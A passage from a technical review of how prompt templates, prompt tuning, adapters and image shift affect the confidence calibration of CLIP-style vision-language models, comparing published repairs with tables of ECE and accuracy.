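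The average distance from the centre can also miss names that are close to each other, as *O-TPT* (Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues, 2025) points out. If fifty dog breeds sit in one tight bunch and fifty orchids in another on the opposite side, every name is far from the centre and dispersion is near its maximum, but the breeds are almost indistinguishable. *O-TPT* proposes looking at the angles between names instead, and reports that templates with lower ECE had lower cosine similarity between names. For vectors of length 1, however, the average squared distance from the centre is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs, so this is largely the same finding as the one for dispersion.

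Their remedy is to push the vectors for all class names towards right angles with one another. *A-TPT* (2025) objects that this fails when there are more classes than dimensions. ViT-B/16's vectors have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of them can be at right angles to one another, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

The correlation is also hard to interpret because spreading the names out should raise confidence. One name's lead over another can't exceed the distance between their vectors, so moving names apart makes larger leads possible. Larger leads would improve calibration if the template leaves CLIP underconfident and worsen it if the template leaves CLIP overconfident. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so the correlation doesn't show which of these happened. Fitting a separate temperature for each of the 80 templates could show this. If dispersion works mainly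 by stretching all the leads, the correlation should then disappear.

Fillioux and colleagues take the rise in confidence to be the main danger. When the O-TPT method pushed "annual crop land" and "permanent crop land" apart, the model kept its wrong answer and became confident in it. Across pairs of land-use classes, it was overconfident mainly where the names had been most similar to begin with. To explain this they derive a minimum confidence for N names:

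minimum confidence = 1 / [1 + (N − 1) × exp(−(1 − μ) / τ)]

Here μ is the cosine similarity of the two closest names, so pushing those names apart raises the minimum. They state that the formula holds for every image, but it can't, because an image equally similar to all N names gets a confidence of exactly 1/N. It does hold when the image vector coincides with the vector of its predicted class, but that requires a similarity of 1, and real similarities are far lower. The crop-land example and the measurements remain valid, and they are evidence against using dispersion as a goal in itself, as Yoon and colleagues later did in a tuning method.

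### Does averaging templates help?

If no single template is reliably best, averaging several is a natural response. Yoon and colleagues averaged CLIP's scores over "a photo of a", "a photo of the", "a picture of a" and "a picture of the", without any tuning. In the table, each model's first row is the mean over their eleven datasets, the second is the mean over the four shifted versions of ImageNet, and each remaining row is a single test set.

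| Model and test images | Accuracy, one template (%) | Accuracy, four (%) | ECE, one template (points) | ECE, four (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, eleven datasets | 63.7 | 64.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| ViT-B/16, shifted ImageNet | 57.2 | 58.4 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, textures | 44.3 | 45.6 | 8.5 | 13.8 |
| RN50, eleven datasets | 55.9 | 57.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| RN50, shifted ImageNet | 40.6 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
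| RN50, textures | 40.0 | 41.0 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| RN50, ImageNet-Sketch | 33.3 | 34.7 | 3.2 | 10.9 |

Averaging improved accuracy in every row but did not reliably improve calibration. RN50's mean calibration error was unchanged because large increases and decreases cancelled out. On textures, the same four templates halved RN50's calibration error but raised ViT-B/16's by more than half.

Averaging templates can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether they disagree only about the runner-up or about the winner. Suppose two templates each put "leopard" first with 88% confidence. In one, "jaguar" is 0.02 behind and "cheetah" is 0.06 behind, and in the other these gaps are swapped. Averaging leaves both rivals 0.04 behind, and the confidence rises to 96%. Now suppose there are only two names, and one template puts "leopard" ahead by 0.02 while the other puts "jaguar" ahead by the same amount.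 Each template is 88% confident, but averaging them gives 50%.

More elaborate methods weight some templates more than others. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) scores each template on the test images without using their labels, and reaches 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) favours templates that help with the classes CLIP recognises worst, and drops those with low weights. Neither method uses calibration to choose the weights, so either could raise both accuracy and ECE, as the plain average did for ViT-B/16.

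Averaging over altered copies of the image has done better than averaging over templates. Liang and colleagues used the single template "a photo of a" and averaged untuned ViT-B/16's probabilities for the original image and the altered copies on which the model was most confident. On the eleven datasets, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.2% and ECE fell slightly, from 4.3 points to 4.0. On shifted ImageNet, accuracy rose by 4.6 points and ECE stayed at 5.0. ZERO, which instead counts each copy's answer as a vote, reached a similar accuracy, but its ECE was 18.2 points on the eleven datasets and 19.5 on shifted ImageNet. Voting ignores how uncertain the model was about each copy, and the model tends to make the same mistake on copies of one image.

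## Why does tuning on some classes distort confidence on others?

A user who has a few labelled images can leave the words around the class name to training. In prompt tuning, adjustable vectors take the place of the prompt template, and training changes them until the right classes become more probable. The standard method is CoOp (Context Optimization, 2022). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, ran it in these steps:

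1. CoOp puts 16 adjustable vectors in front of each class name, where the text network would otherwise receive "a photo of a". All classes share the same 16 vectors.
2. The text network turns each sequence into a class-name vector, and the softmax gives every class a probability in the usual way.
3. For each labelled image, CoOp computes the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the right class.
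4. It moves the 16 vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and makes 200 passes through the images.

Prompt tuning leaves both of CLIP's networks unchanged and learns vectors that go before the class name in the text input. These learned vectors need not correspond to real words, but they can precede any class name, including names not used in tuning. An image has the same vector before and after tuning, so any change in confidence comes from the vectors that the text network produces for the class names.

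To test how well tuning generalises, researchers split a dataset's classes into a base half and a new half. They tune on 16 labelled images of each base class, then test on other images of the base classes and on images of the new classes. In each test, the model chooses only among the classes in that half, which is easier than choosing from the full list. Untuned ViT-B/16 classifies 72.4% of images correctly on ImageNet's base half, compared with 66.7% on the full list. The figures below are therefore not comparable with full-list figures. Unless stated otherwise, they are for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and are averaged over the eleven datasets that Yoon and colleagues also used.

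### Two faults that seldom occur together

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested seven tuning methods and concluded that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. Besides CoOp, they tested CoCoOp, which adapts the learned vectors to each image, and MaPLe and PromptSRC, which also tune vectors on the image side. ProDA learns a distribution over prompts instead of a single one. KgCoOp and ProGrad keep the tuned model close to untuned CLIP. The table gives ECE in points, and its last two columns show ECE on new classes after two corrections explained below.

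| Method | Base classes | New classes | New, after temperature scaling on base classes | New, after Distance-Aware Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| CoOp | 3.0 | 13.8 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| CoCoOp | 3.7 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| MaPLe | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| PromptSRC | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| ProDA | 5.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| ProGrad | 5.8 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
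| KgCoOp | 5.8 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

No method is much worse calibrated than untuned CLIP on both base and new classes. CoOp is slightly better calibrated than untuned CLIP on base classes, but its error on new classes is three times CLIP's. KgCoOp, ProGrad and ProDA have larger errors than untuned CLIP on base classes, but not on new ones. These errors are averages, and CoOp's varies widely across datasets. Its new-class ECE is 1.8 points on pets and 3.8 on food, but 26.9 on textures and 28.4 on aircraft.

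Temperature scaling is the obvious fix, but the only labelled images available to fit it are of base classes. Wang and colleagues give a detailed example with ProDA on ImageNet. They also tried density-ratio calibration, which adjusts confidence according to how close a test image is to known images.

| ImageNet, ECE in points | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 1.5 | 2.1 |
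| ProDA | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| ProDA with temperature scaling | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| ProDA with density-ratio calibration | 0.7 | 3.9 |

ProDA was underconfident on the base classes, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and raised confidence on all classes. This corrected the base classes but made the new ones overconfident. Similarly, the temperature that Ferdous fitted on clean photographs worsened an assistant's calibration in low light. Before scaling, ProDA's calibration error on new classes was lower than untuned CLIP's, so tuning does not always harm calibration on new classes. Across the eleven datasets, scaling raised the new-class calibration error of six of the seven methods.

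Labels for the new classes would not fix the method either, because the base and new classes need different temperatures. When Wang, Wang and colleagues fitted CoOp's temperature on new-class images, calibration error on those classes fell from 13.8 points to 7.6, but error on the base classes rose from 3.0 to 13.1.

### Names that drift

Distance-Aware Calibration, which gives each new class its own temperature, came out of an observation about CLIP's text vectors. The vectors for base and new class names lie in the same region before tuning, but a two-dimensional plot showed a clear gap between them after CoOp tuning on textures. On several datasets, the new classes whose vectors lay furthest from those of the base classes had the highest confidence and the largest calibration errors.

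The method measures this with a proximity score for each new name w:

proximity(w) = exp(−average distance from w to its 5 nearest base names)

The method computes the score with the tuned vectors and divides it by the score with the untuned ones. The ratio, γ, depends only on how much the average distance grew. If it grew from 0.5 to 0.8, then γ = exp(−0.3) = 0.74. Whenever the tuned model picks that class, the method multiplies all the model's scores by 0.74, which is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1.35. In the earlier example with the cat, fox and lynx, confidence in "cat" would fall from 0.88 to 0.81. Base classes keep γ = 1, so nothing changes for them.

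Distance-Aware Calibration, which uses only class names, reduced CoOp's average new-class ECE from 13.84 points to 7.00. This is slightly better than the result from a single temperature fitted on labelled new-class images. The largest drop was on textures, from 26.9 points to 10.5, and it came mainly from confident answers. Among answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 42 points to 11. The method reduced average ECE by at most 0.2 points for KgCoOp and PromptSRC, whose new-class ECE was already no higher than untuned CLIP's. On ImageNet, it raised ProDA's ECE from 1.6 points to 2.4.

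However, distance from the base names cannot by itself cause overconfidence. The test on new classes leaves the base names off the class list, and CLIP's confidence depends only on the gaps between the highest-scoring name and the other names on the list. If all the new names moved away from the base names together and the gaps between their scores stayed the same, confidence would not change. The drift must therefore accompany some other change that widens those gaps.

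### Names that spread

Wang, Li and Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, find that tuning moves the text vectors of class names apart. Cross-entropy training lowers an image's similarity to every wrong name, and because the image vector is fixed, only the name vectors can move. The vectors for classes left out of tuning spread apart too, because all names share the learned prompt vectors.

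The spread here is each name's average distance to its nearest neighbours, a more local measure than text feature dispersion. On a dataset of human actions, CoOp increased this spread for both base and new names. On textures, the gap between the top score and the others widened for both base and new classes. The higher confidence suits the base classes because tuning also raises accuracy there, but accuracy doesn't rise on new classes, so the model becomes overconfident. As with text feature dispersion, spreading the names improves calibration only where confidence would otherwise be too low.

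KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization, 2023) adds a penalty to CoOp's loss for moving the tuned name vectors away from those of a hand-written template. With a strong penalty, the name vectors spread little and confidence stays near that of untuned CLIP. Accuracy on base classes still rises from 69.5% to 82.3%, so the model ends up underconfident there. Average confidence on these classes also rises somewhat, from at most 73% to at least 76%, since it cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

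In Wang, Li and Wei's averages, CoOp's accuracy on new classes falls from 74.3% to 61.7% after tuning, although they describe it as nearly unchanged. ECE rises from 4.6 to 14.6 points. Since average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, confidence rose by at most 6.6 points, while accuracy fell by 12.6. In these runs, CoOp became overconfident on new classes more because its accuracy fell than because its confidence rose.

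### Holding unrelated words in place

KgCoOp's penalty restrains the base names as well as the new ones. Dynamic Outlier Regularization, the remedy that Wang, Li and Wei propose, leaves the base names free. It takes nouns from WordNet, removes the base classes, and keeps the nouns that untuned CLIP places closest to them. At each training step it draws a random batch of these nouns, computes their vectors with the learned prompt and with "a photo of a", and adds a penalty to the loss:

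penalty = 1 − average cosine similarity between each noun's tuned and untuned vectors

The nouns stand in for the new classes, which the person tuning the model may not know yet. CoOp's new-class ECE fell from 14.6 points to 6.5, and its base-class ECE fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7. New-class accuracy rose from 61.7% to 72.0%, which is more than new-class ECE fell, so the higher accuracy could explain the whole improvement in new-class calibration without any drop in confidence.

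WordNet might contain the new classes, which would make the test too easy. When Wang, Li and Wei removed every new class from the pool of nouns, the error was 6.8 points instead of 6.5, so overlap explains little of the result. The choice of nouns also made little difference. In a separate comparison, closely related nouns gave an error of 7.1 points, random ones 7.3 and the least related ones 7.7. Using the real names of the new classes gave 4.3. Someone who knows the future classes but has no images of them would therefore do better to use their real names.

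The method lowered new-class error for all nine tuning methods in the study, but it lowered base-class error only for CoOp. Base-class error rose for the other eight, usually by less than half a point, though for DEPT it rose from 6.0 points to 7.7.

### Margins and moments

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, add two penalties to the loss, one for each half of the classes. The first concerns the margin m, the score of the right class minus the highest score among the wrong ones:

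margin penalty = −0.1 × average of m + 0.01 × variance of m

Lowering it makes margins larger and more even, which should cure underconfidence on base classes. The second penalty, moment matching, compares the tuned name vectors with the untuned ones as a group:

moment penalty = |μ − μ₀|² + |Σ − Σ₀|²

Here μ is the mean of the tuned vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely and in which directions they spread. The subscript 0 marks the same quantities for untuned CLIP. This penalty is looser than KgCoOp's because the vectors for individual names can move as long as the mean and covariance of the group stay the same.

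With both penalties, CoOp's ECE fell from 6.4 to 2.9 points on base classes and from 12.5 to 4.8 points on new classes. New-class accuracy rose by only one point, so the penalties, unlike Dynamic Outlier Regularization, must have worked mainly by lowering confidence.

Moment matching appears to account for all of the calibration improvement on new classes. The paper tests the penalties separately with MaPLe on ten datasets and reports an average ECE of 5.1 points for the margin penalty alone. But the ten values it lists average 6.2, the same as MaPLe without any penalty on those datasets. Adding moment matching lowers the average to 4.5.

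The evidence that the penalties beat simpler methods is mixed. On base classes, temperature scaling gave CoOp an ECE of 2.96 points, almost the same as the 2.93 with the penalties. Accuracy was 83.1% with temperature scaling and 81.0% without it. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the two figures must come from separately tuned models. On every dataset, the new-class results for Distance-Aware Calibration are identical to those that Wang, Wang and colleagues published, so they also come from other tuned models.

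Differences between tuning runs can be as large as the effects under study. Sharifdeen and colleagues report a baseline calibration error of 6.4 points for CoOp on base classes, while Wang, Wang and colleagues found 3.0 with the same model and datasets. Over half of the difference comes from aircraft, where the errors are 25.7 and 5.6 points. The larger error is almost certainly overconfidence, because accuracy was 35% and underconfidence of that size would mean an average confidence below 10%. CoOp can therefore become badly overconfident on the classes it was tuned on. Sharifdeen's team used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which may explain their larger error. ProDA's baselines also differ. The supplement to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that a repair lowered new-class ECE from 9.0 points to 3.4, but Wang, Wang and colleagues measured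 4.5 on the same ten datasets without any repair.

In *M-PFT*, a newer method from an overlapping team, Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) argue that tuning causes underconfidence on the base classes by making the class names bunch together, which limits how far the top class can lead the others. That is the opposite of the spreading that Wang, Li and Wei measured. Ahamed's team supports the argument with a formula for the largest possible lead, but the limit is far too loose to matter. Even when two names are very close, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, the formula allows one to be almost 500 million times as probable as the other. The team also acknowledges that, across datasets, the angles between base names correlated only weakly with ECE on the base classes.

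In experiments with MaPLe, a penalty that pushes the embeddings of class names apart lowered base-class ECE from 3.3 points to 2.5 but raised new-class ECE from 6.2 to 6.8. One would expect this if spreading the embeddings raises confidence on both sets of classes. A penalty on the angle between each name's tuned and untuned embeddings barely changed base-class ECE and lowered new-class ECE to 4.3.

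Tuning with CoOp harms calibration on new classes for both CLIP and SigLIP, but the harm is smaller for SigLIP, whose new-class error rose from 3.2 points to 6.9. With both penalties, the error fell from 6.9 points to 4.9 on SigLIP and from 12.6 to 4.8 on CLIP.

### Using the untuned model as a reference

Contrast-aware calibration compares the tuned and untuned models on each test image. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, take the similarities s₁ … s_N from the tuned model and u₁ … u_N from the untuned one, and compute a multiplier γ for the tuned model's scores:

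z = (|s₁ − u₁| + |s₂ − u₂| + … + |s_N − u_N|) / N

γ = 1.1 × exp(−15z)

The multiplier γ is above 1 and raises confidence if the two models agree closely, but it is below 1 and lowers confidence if they differ by more than about 0.006 on average. To strengthen the correction, the method squares γ when it is above 1 or below 0.9. Because γ comes from the image's own scores, the method can correct confidence on both base and new classes.

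The study covers five tuning methods and leaves out CoOp because of its low accuracy. The average ECE fell from 5.3 points to 4.2 on new classes and from 4.4 to 3.3 on base classes. In the same tests, Distance-Aware Calibration worsened calibration on new classes for four of the five methods and improved it only for MaPLe. Wang, Wang and colleagues, however, had found an average improvement for all five.

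The correction's results depend heavily on the constants 1.1 and 15. Replacing 15 with 20 raises the average new-class error to 6.3 points, and replacing 1.1 with 1.05 raises it to 5.7, so either change leaves the models worse calibrated than with no correction. Lv and colleagues justify their choice with results on the same eleven datasets, so the gain may not carry over to others. γ can also change without any change in the model's confidence. If tuning raised an image's similarity to every name by 0.02, all the leads and probabilities would stay the same, but γ would drop to 0.81, or 0.66 after squaring.

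### What each repair needs

All the methods start from a model that has been tuned, or is about to be tuned, on labelled images of base classes. None trains on images of the new classes. The table shows what else each method needs and how it affects CoOp.

| Repair | When it acts | What else it needs | Base-class ECE | New-class ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | After tuning | More labelled base-class images | 3.0 → 2.6 | 13.8 → 13.0 |
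| Distance-Aware Calibration | After tuning | Names of the new classes | 3.0 → 3.0 | 13.8 → 7.0 |
| KgCoOp's penalty | During tuning | A hand-written template | 3.1 → 5.8 | 14.5 → 4.5 |
| Dynamic Outlier Regularization | During tuning | A large list of nouns | 3.1 → 2.7 | 14.6 → 6.5 |
| Margin and moment penalties | During tuning | The untuned name vectors | 6.4 → 2.9 | 12.5 → 4.8 |
| M-PFT (ten datasets) | During tuning | The untuned name vectors | 6.8 → 2.9 | 12.6 → 4.8 |
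| Contrast-aware calibration | At each prediction | The untuned model's scores for the image | not tested | not tested |

M-PFT's baseline figures match those of Sharifdeen and colleagues when ImageNet is excluded. The last two penalty methods therefore appear to share one set of CoOp runs, in which case the match does not independently confirm the baseline.

Some of the methods need more than the table shows. Sharifdeen's team chose the strength of its penalties by looking at accuracy and ECE on three of the eleven test datasets, including the new classes in those datasets. Doubling the chosen strength of moment matching raised the new-class error on those three from 3.2 to 5.2 points. A user without labelled images of new classes cannot tune the strength this way and has to hope that the published setting suits the task.

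KgCoOp's penalty, the oldest of those added during tuning, gives the lowest calibration error in the table on new classes but the highest on base classes. Even its new-class error is only about as low as untuned CLIP's, which is 4.4 to 4.6 points. Untuned CLIP is also more accurate on new classes (74.3%) than CoOp with the margin and moment penalties (69.3%). If the class list contains only new classes, the simplest fix for a CoOp-tuned model is to go back to the untuned one.

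That advice holds less generally for more recent tuning methods. In the comparison by Ahamed and colleagues, HiCroPL classified 77.5% of new-class images correctly with an ECE of 3.7 points, better than untuned CLIP on both measures, without calibration repair. Going back to the untuned model also does not work when base and new classes share one list, because the user does not know in advance which kind of class an image belongs to. The standard protocol tests base and new classes separately, so it does not measure a tuned model's calibration when the model has to choose between them.

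## Does tuning also distort confidence on new kinds of image?

CoOp became overconfident on new classes even with ordinary pictures. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) instead kept the classes the same and changed the kind of picture. They tuned OpenAI's RN50 and ViT-B/16 on 16 photographs of each ImageNet class and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

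Besides prompt tuning, they tested adapters, which leave CLIP's two networks unchanged and learn a correction to their output vectors. CLIP-Adapter passes the vectors through a few extra layers and mixes the result with the originals. TaskRes adds a learned offset to each class-name vector. TIP-Adapter compares the test image with stored vectors of the labelled images as well as with the class-name vectors. A linear probe learns one vector per class, which here starts as the class-name vector. They also tested test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which uses no labels and adjusts the prompt for each test image so that the model's predictions on altered copies of that image become more confident.

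The table shows averages over the four shifted test sets.

| Method | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 ECE (points) | RN50 accuracy (%) | RN50 ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 57.2 | 4.8 | 40.6 | 7.2 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.6 | 7.8 | 34.1 | 15.5 |
| TaskRes | 58.0 | 7.5 | 41.2 | 11.3 |
| TIP-Adapter | 35.9 | 63.6 | 41.5 | 19.0 |
| Linear probe | 53.6 | 12.9 | 36.3 | 18.6 |
| CoOp | 58.4 | 6.6 | 40.9 | 11.0 |
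| CoCoOp | 59.7 | 4.8 | 43.4 | 7.7 |
| TPT | 60.9 | 11.8 | 43.9 | 17.6 |

Murugesan and colleagues conclude that adapters, prompt tuning and test-time tuning all substantially worsen calibration. The evidence is strong for adapters and TPT but mixed for prompt tuning. CoCoOp barely changed ViT-B/16's ECE, and MaPLe lowered it to 4.1 points while raising accuracy to 60.1%.

With ViT-B/16, TIP-Adapter's accuracy and ECE add up to more than 99 on each test set, so it was almost certainly about 99% confident regardless of the image. Nothing similar happened with RN50, and the method is sensitive to its settings, so this may reflect a failed run more than a property of adapters.

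The causes of the rise in ECE also differ between methods. CLIP-Adapter lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 6.5 points and raised its ECE by 3.0, so the fall in accuracy could explain the higher ECE without any rise in confidence. TPT raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 7.0, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy did.

Tuning ViT-B/16 with CoOp improved its calibration on ImageNet-R, cutting ECE from 3.6 points to 0.6, but raised ECE on ImageNet-A from 8.4 to 14.4. The untuned model is probably a little underconfident on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons, so a general rise in confidence improves calibration there and worsens it elsewhere.

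Image shift can harm calibration more than class shift does. Murugesan's team tested the ImageNet-tuned CoOp prompt for RN50 on ten other datasets with different classes. The average ECE was 6.6 points, compared with 4.4 for untuned CLIP, a smaller increase than on the shifted ImageNet sets. CoOp's far larger calibration errors on new classes came from prompts tuned on half the classes of a single dataset, often a few dozen, so the narrowness of the tuning data may matter as much as the type of shift.

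### A wider range of scores

Logits are the scores that go into the softmax. One explanation of overconfidence in ordinary classifiers is that training increases the logit norm, the length of the vector these scores form. Murugesan and colleagues reject this explanation for CLIP and attribute its overconfidence to the logit range, the highest score minus the lowest.

Suppose two classes have scores of 25 and 23, a gap of 2 that gives a confidence of 88%. If tuning changes the scores to 15 and 12, the chosen class stays the same, but the gap grows to 3 and the confidence rises to 95%, even though the norm falls from 34 to 19. Adding 10 to both scores would raise the norm again and leave the confidence at 95%, because confidence depends only on the gap. The measurements fit this account, since tuning lowered the norm of CLIP's scores while the range and the ECE tended to rise together. The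 range widens because cross-entropy training keeps rewarding a larger lead after the right class is already ahead.

With two classes, the range equals the winner's lead, but with 1,000 classes it does not. In the earlier example, the scores for "cat", "fox" and "lynx" were 28, 26 and 22. Lowering "lynx" to 10 triples the range, from 6 to 18, but raises the confidence in "cat" only from 87.9% to 88.1%. The paper's proof covers the case where tuning multiplies every score by the same number, which scales the range and all the leads by that number. If tuning scales the scores unevenly, the range can be a poor guide to confidence.

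### Holding scores to the untuned range

Murugesan and colleagues propose three remedies, each of which takes untuned CLIP's highest and lowest scores for the same image as limits:

- Zero-shot normalisation acts during tuning. It stretches or shrinks the scores to fit the limits before computing the loss.
- The range penalty also acts during tuning. It adds to the loss 10 times the total amount by which scores fall outside the limits.
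- Sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS) leaves tuning alone and rescales the scores at each prediction.

SaLS amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every image:

T = (highest − lowest tuned score) / (highest − lowest untuned score)

If the tuned scores span 22 and the untuned ones 16, T is 22/16, or 1.375. Dividing by T shrinks a lead of 3 over a single close rival to 2.2 and lowers the confidence from 95% to 90%. The method needs no labels, but it needs the untuned model's scores for every image. Unlike contrast-aware calibration, it is unaffected by adding a constant to all the scores, as it should be.

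The table gives the ECE of ViT-B/16 in points, averaged over the same four test sets.

| Method | No remedy | Zero-shot normalisation | Range penalty | SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Adapter | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| TaskRes | 7.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| TIP-Adapter | 63.6 | 58.3 | 41.0 | 44.4 |
| Linear probe | 12.9 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| CoOp | 6.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| CoCoOp | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

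SaLS never made the average worse. With RN50, it cut CLIP-Adapter's error from 15.5 points to 9.0 and CoOp's from 11.0 to 7.8, but TPT's only from 17.6 to 15.4. Zero-shot normalisation did best for three of the methods but clearly harmed CLIP-Adapter.

TIP-Adapter shows that the range of a model's scores is a weak explanation for its miscalibration. After SaLS, its scores span exactly the same range as untuned CLIP's, yet its ECE is still 44.4 points. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average confidence is about 80%, while untuned CLIP's is at most 62%.

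Narrowing the range too far can worsen calibration. When the team halved the untuned range, the ECE of CoOp with RN50 rose from 7.8 points to 24.4. The untuned range is a useful limit because untuned CLIP is fairly well calibrated on most of these images, but the remedy also brings back the untuned model's calibration errors. On ImageNet-R, SaLS raised the ECE of CoOp with ViT-B/16 from 0.6 points back to 2.7.

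The obvious alternative is ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on ImageNet photographs. Murugesan and colleagues did not include it in their comparison because it needs a large labelled set and can fail under shift. But for untuned CLIP, about fifty images were enough to fit a temperature that also worked on sketches and renditions.

### When tuning changes the image network too

Temperature scaling does restore calibration in some models that were tuned much more heavily. Tu and colleagues examined 44 CLIP models whose image networks had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and measured calibration on ImageNet and six shifted test sets. Fine-tuning raised the calibration error, as few-shot tuning did. The effect of temperature scaling depended on the fine-tuning recipe.

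Two fine-tuning methods restored calibration. LP-FT trains a linear classifier on the frozen network before fine-tuning the network itself, and WiSE-FT averages the weights of the fine-tuned and untuned models. FLYP, which continues CLIP's contrastive training with class names as captions, improved accuracy but left the model overconfident, so keeping the original training objective is not enough to preserve calibration. PromptSRC, one of the gentler forms of prompt tuning, preserved both accuracy and calibration.

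These results don't show whether temperature scaling would work as well for CoOp or an adapter. Full fine-tuning changes the image vectors, while CoOp changes only the class-name vectors. A developer who fine-tunes on all of ImageNet can also set aside plenty of labelled photographs to fit a temperature, but someone with only 16 per class can't.

### Penalising the shift during tuning

Khan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models*, try to prevent the damage with two additions to the loss. Covariate shift is an image shift in which the right label for any given picture stays the same. Their method, CalShift, minimises:

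loss = CLIP's contrastive loss + λ₁ × I(θ) + λ₂ × CMP

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's log-probabilities curve as its parameters θ change. Penalising it favours parameters that could move a little without much effect, in the hope that the model will then also tolerate a change in the data. CMP, the confidence misalignment penalty, is meant to discourage confident mistakes:

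CMP = p(right class) / sum of p over the wrong classes that are more probable than the right one

As printed, the formula works against that aim. If the right class has a probability of 0.2 and one wrong class has 0.6, CMP is 0.33. If the model improves so that these probabilities become 0.3 and 0.5, CMP rises to 0.6, so minimising the loss would discourage the improvement. The code used for the experiments may use a different form.

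The penalty's gains are small. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in ECE of up to 5.82%, is relative. It comes from Office-Home, a set of images of household objects in several visual styles, where CoOp's ECE fell from 2.92 points to 2.75. On the four shifted ImageNet sets, the ECE of ViT-B/16 averaged 4.8 points untuned, 7.8 with CoOp and 7.5 with the penalty. On ImageNet-A alone it was 8.3, 15.3 and 15.0. The penalty removed less than a tenth of the error that tuning had added. The CoOp figures also confirm the pattern that Murugesan's team found, including a slightly lower error on ImageNet-R.

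### Retinas, tissue and chest X-rays

Sketches and cartoons are convenient tests, but hospitals more often face a change of camera, staining method or patient group. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight contrastive models under such changes. Four are OpenAI's CLIP models, and the others (PLIP, QuiltNet, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP) learned from medical images and text. The team tuned them with CoOp on 16 images per class and compared several calibration methods.

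The benchmark comprises 1,638 runs: 546 combinations of model, dataset and method, each run with three random seeds. More than three quarters of the runs use fundus photographs, images of the back of the eye that the models grade for diabetic retinopathy. The benchmark covers all eight models on fundus photographs but only two on histopathology (images of tissue) and two on chest X-rays, which makes 12 settings in all. In the shifted tests, the team tuned on one dataset and tested on others of the same image type. The datasets differ in their patients and in how common each disease grade is, as well as in how the images look.

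CoOp's average ECE over the 12 settings was 6.7 points in-domain and 19.5 under shift. The team's remedy is a margin regulariser with the same formula and weights as the margin penalty in the previous section, but it counts the right class's margin over every wrong class, not only the strongest.

The table shows ECE in points for four of the settings and the average of all 12.

| Model and images | CoOp, in-domain | With regulariser | CoOp, shifted | With regulariser |
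|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fundus | 4.4 | 3.4 | 33.7 | 20.1 |
| QuiltNet, fundus | 3.5 | 2.4 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 7.8 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| PLIP, histopathology | 7.0 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Average of 12 settings | 6.7 | 5.9 | 19.5 | 18.6 |

In-domain, the regulariser had the lowest ECE of any method in 10 of the 12 settings, although its advantage over plain CoOp was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Under shift, it had the lowest ECE in 4 of 12, and its advantage was not significant against any method. It reduced ECE by about 0.8 points on average in both cases, far less than the 13 points that the shift adds. Sharifdeen and colleagues designed the regulariser to correct underconfidence, and it raised the ECE of both histopathology models, which were already overconfident.

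The benchmark also tested zero-shot normalisation and the range penalty, but the untuned model was a poor reference for them, since untuned ViT-B/16 grades only 9% of fundus photographs correctly. Zero-shot normalisation raised the tuned model's in-domain ECE from 4.4 points to 26.5. On APTOS, one of the four fundus datasets, the model was right 76% of the time with an ECE of 39 points. The error must be mainly underconfidence, because overconfidence of that size would put average confidence above 100%. These figures imply an average confidence of about 37%, almost the same as the untuned model's. Under shift, accuracy fell to 39%, so such low confidence was closer to the truth, and the ECE was 15.8 points, compared with 33.7 for plain CoOp.

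KgCoOp, which also keeps the tuned model close to the untuned one, did well on new classes of everyday images. But on the shifted medical datasets, its average accuracy was 21% and its ECE was 47 points, the worst of the five alternatives to CoOp tested. HiCroPL had the lowest ECE of the five, at 14.7 points.

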